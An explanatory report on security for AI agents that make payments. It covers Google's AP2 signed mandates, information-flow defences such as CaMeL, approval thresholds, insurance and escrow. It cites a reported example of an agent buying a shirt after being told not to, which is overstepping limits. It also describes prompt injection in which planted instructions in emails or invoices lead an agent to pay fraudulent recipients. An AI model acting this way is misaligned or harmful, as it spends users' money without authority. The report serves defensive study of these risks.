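Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a user's permission in signed mandates that other companies can check. In the current version, 0.2, from April 2026, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Descriptions of the first version, such as *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), use the older names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

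An open mandate sets conditions for a future purchase, while a closed mandate authorises one exact purchase. If an employee wants the agent to buy printer paper from supplier A while they are away, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires roughly these steps:

1. The agent drafts open mandates, for example for 40 boxes of paper from A at a total of at most $1,200.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved, shows the draft to the employee, who approves it. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
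3. A signs the final order, including the price.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. Both contain a hash of the order, so nobody can use the payment for a different one.
5. A and the payment companies check the mandates and complete the sale.

An employee who is present throughout approves the final order directly, and the open mandates are unnecessary.

| Who checks | What they can verify |
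|---|---|
| Merchant | The order is the one it signed, and the items, quantities and merchant meet the user's conditions |
| Provider of the card or account details, and the card network | The payee, amount, payment method and date meet the user's conditions |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment belongs to this order |

The condition on items comes closest to capturing the purpose of a purchase. If the employee signed for 40 boxes of paper, an order for chairs fails, although it would pass if the mandate limited only the merchant and the amount.

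A larger gap comes before the signature, because the specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants before drafting the mandate. An agent that has misread a request or followed a planted instruction can draft a plausible mandate for the wrong thing, and the employee may sign it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that valid signatures do not show that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information behind it. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* partly anticipates this. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on the signed conditions to limit the damage. There is little practical evidence of how well this works, since Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their own.

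### Accurate records of an unwanted purchase

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

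AP2 should stop the simplest version of this, because a merchant that follows it must refuse an order without a mandate. But suppose an open mandate that the user signed last week for a shirt under $30 is still valid. The purchase then meets the signed conditions, and the new instruction exists only in the agent provider's records. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which makes this case less likely.

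Luitel suggests giving each task its own reference, linked to signed limits such as "no purchase". The retailer would check these limits before completing the order. This would protect the user in the shirt example if the agent's provider correctly translated the request into limits. It would not help a user who allowed the agent to buy a shirt and then disliked its choice.

In an article that also appeared in Stuff as *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Luitel points out that AP2 does not decide who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. The specification explicitly leaves both matters to others.

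The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that, under ordinary agency law, the first question in a dispute would be whether the agent acted within its authority. Authority can be express, such as an instruction to buy two concert tickets for up to $400 each, or implied, such as an instruction to repeat the usual grocery order. Courts had not yet applied these principles to AI agents when the firm wrote. A mandate is good evidence of express authority but much weaker evidence of what the user left to the agent's judgment.

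Another law firm, Hogan Lovells, notes that payment providers must ultimately reimburse consumers for payments they did not authorise, and that a customer could plausibly blame the agent. Mandates would help a bank reject false claims, but they could also hurt an honest customer. If the company's employee had signed a broad mandate for supplier A, the supplier could use it as evidence that the company agreed to buy the chairs.

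### Rules on where an address came from

A company that often pays new suppliers cannot put every recipient on an allowlist in advance. It could instead block payments to any address the agent took from an email, even one not known to be bad.

The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) can enforce such a rule. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes its design, which uses two language models. One plans the task and writes a program to carry it out, but never directly reads emails or other untrusted material. The other reads that material and can return only values, such as an address or an amount. Ordinary software labels each value with its source and passes the label on to anything calculated from it.

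Suppose an employee says, "Pay the invoice in supplier A's latest email." The first model writes a program that fetches the email, has the second model extract the details, and calls the payment tool. If the payment tool requires a trusted recipient, it rejects the address from the email, however convincing the message is, but would accept the address in the company's supplier file.

This protection reduces what the agent can do. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Their later agent, Randori, performed about as well with its own checks on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

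Tracking labels correctly is also difficult. Garby and colleagues found that a program in CaMeL could reveal whether an account balance was above a threshold. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the line that changes it runs, so a variable left unchanged can reveal the answer without being marked secret. Their own language comes with mathematical proofs that it prevents this kind of leak. It also has an explicit operation that marks an untrusted value as trusted. The company could use this operation after an employee has phoned supplier A to confirm a new address, and an auditor could later find each place where the software used it.

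*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two sets of rules on the whole AgentDojo benchmark, which includes banking and other tasks.

| Protection | Usefulness without attacks | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Rules on the origin of each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| No important action after reading untrusted content | 33.2% | 34.4% |

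The strictest rule would be almost useless for paying invoices, because the agent has to read what a supplier wrote. Checking each argument separately suits this task better, since the agent can read the invoice and still take the address from the supplier file.

But neither CaMeL nor its successors would detect that the invoice for the chairs is false. A's address comes from a trusted file. The amount comes from the invoice, so requiring the amount to come from a trusted source would also block genuine invoices, unless the company could take it from its own order.

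### Asking a person above a threshold

A company can let its agent make small payments alone and require approval for large ones. With a threshold of 2,000 USDC, an employee would review two of the agent's 40 monthly payments, but not the invoice for the chairs. AP2 also lets a merchant or payment provider bring the user back to approve the final order, but a dishonest merchant has no reason to do so.

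The employee would get 480 requests a year if they reviewed every payment. If one were false, someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.8% of the time. It is hard to stay attentive to a task like that. The Citigroup trader failed as a check by dismissing a long list of warnings without scrolling through it. But those warnings all concerned one order, so the case is better evidence about overload than about fatigue from months of routine approvals, and we can't estimate an error rate for either from it.

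An approval request for "1,200 USDC to supplier A" looks normal to an employee who knows A, but "no matching order found" gives the employee a reason to stop. The company should therefore ask for approval when a payment is large, has no matching order, or is unusual for that supplier.

It could also review a random 10% of small payments, about four a month. Each false invoice would then have a 10% chance of review. If A sent ten, the employee would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of reviewing at least one. Random review would probably expose repeated fraud eventually, but it is weak protection against a single false invoice. As with other approvals, the request has to reach the employee through a device the agent does not control.

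### Insurance and escrow

Insurance compensates the user after a bad payment. In Hua and colleagues' system, a provider can back only promises that software can check from a record of the agent's actions. For example, it could back "never send money to account 183509" but not "never send money to people I don't like." The table shows how this limit applies to the chairs, and its last two promises extend the researchers' examples.

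| Promise | What the record must contain | Does the payment for the chairs break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only approved merchants | Recipient | No |
| Pay at most 2,000 USDC at once | Amount | No |
| Get approval before paying | An earlier approval of this exact payment | Only if nobody approved it |
| Pay only against a matching order | The order the agent looked up | Yes |
| Buy only what the company needs | Nothing that software can evaluate | Impossible to tell |

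The system detected 92% to 94% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, but only 16% to 19% of the runs with violations in a customer-service benchmark, where much of the evidence was in conversation. The AgentDojo figure also overstates how well the system would detect new attacks, because the researchers wrote some promises around known ones, such as a promise that forbade sending a particular phishing link. A provider could not write such a promise about an attack it had never seen.

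A promise can also be stricter than the user's request. In one test, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address. The system reported a violation because the address was not on the promise's list of recipients. With payments, a provider could have to compensate a user for a transfer the user had requested.

The reserve that pays customers when an agent breaks a promise may also run out. A provider that knows how to make its agent break a promise can do so in its own sessions and collect the payouts. Customers can check the reserve before a session, but the provider can still empty it before they file a claim.

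Escrow delays the final payment instead. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes a protocol in which the buyer and seller sign an agreement and the buyer's money is held until a separate agent has assessed the delivery. If the company paid A only this way, A could not collect for the chairs without an agreement to supply them. The protocol relies on the assessing agent, which an attacker might deceive or take over. For physical goods, someone also has to confirm that the delivery arrived.

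### When the rule itself is wrong

Sometimes the guard works and has enough information, but the owner has written the wrong rule. Suppose supplier B's invoices are always between 300 and 500 USDC, but B shares A's cap of 2,000. A false invoice from B for 1,900 USDC would pass. A cap of 600 for B would have blocked it without affecting any genuine invoice. In the chairs example, however, no cap could have separated the false invoice from a real one for the same amount.

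*Bounded Agents* (2026), a study of security rules for agents that delegate work, attributes four of the failures in its breakdown (22%) to a policy that should have covered a combination of actions but did not. Enforcing the policy more reliably would not have prevented them.

Unclear documentation can also lead to bad rules. AP2 defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example of that rule uses 100.50, which looks like dollars. Another example on the same site uses 20,000 for a limit of $200. The documentation does not specify the unit for a total budget. If the company entered 100,000 to mean $1,000 in cents, and the payment provider read the number as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000 under a correctly signed mandate.

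Before adopting a policy, the company could run it on the past year's payments. It should check which payments the policy would refuse and which permissions nobody has used. If B has never charged more than 500 USDC, a cap of 2,000 gives the agent 1,500 USDC of authority it has never needed. Past payments may not predict future ones, so someone still has to consider new suppliers and rare emergencies.

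### How much freedom to give the agent

Tight rules are easiest to justify when refusals cost little and mistakes cost a lot. Suppose reviewing a refused invoice takes $10 of an employee's time, and paying a false invoice costs the company $1,200. If the employee always decides correctly, a rule that stops one false invoice is worth having as long as it refuses fewer than 120 genuine ones. Refusing a trading agent's transaction can cost much more.

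Tight rules can also prevent an agent from doing much of its job. In tests reported in *Bounded Agents*, two policy systems stopped every attack, but agents under attack completed only about 59% of banking tasks, compared with 87% to 89% of office tasks. Banking tasks may be harder, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Kairos gives a more direct comparison, since refusing uncertain actions instead of holding them for review halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. If a guard keeps refusing reasonable payments, employees may loosen its rules hastily or find ways to pay without it.

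The company could give its agent wide freedom to find suppliers, compare quotes and draft orders, because mistakes there are easy to correct. But it could let the agent pay only for orders that an employee has approved and deliveries that someone has confirmed.
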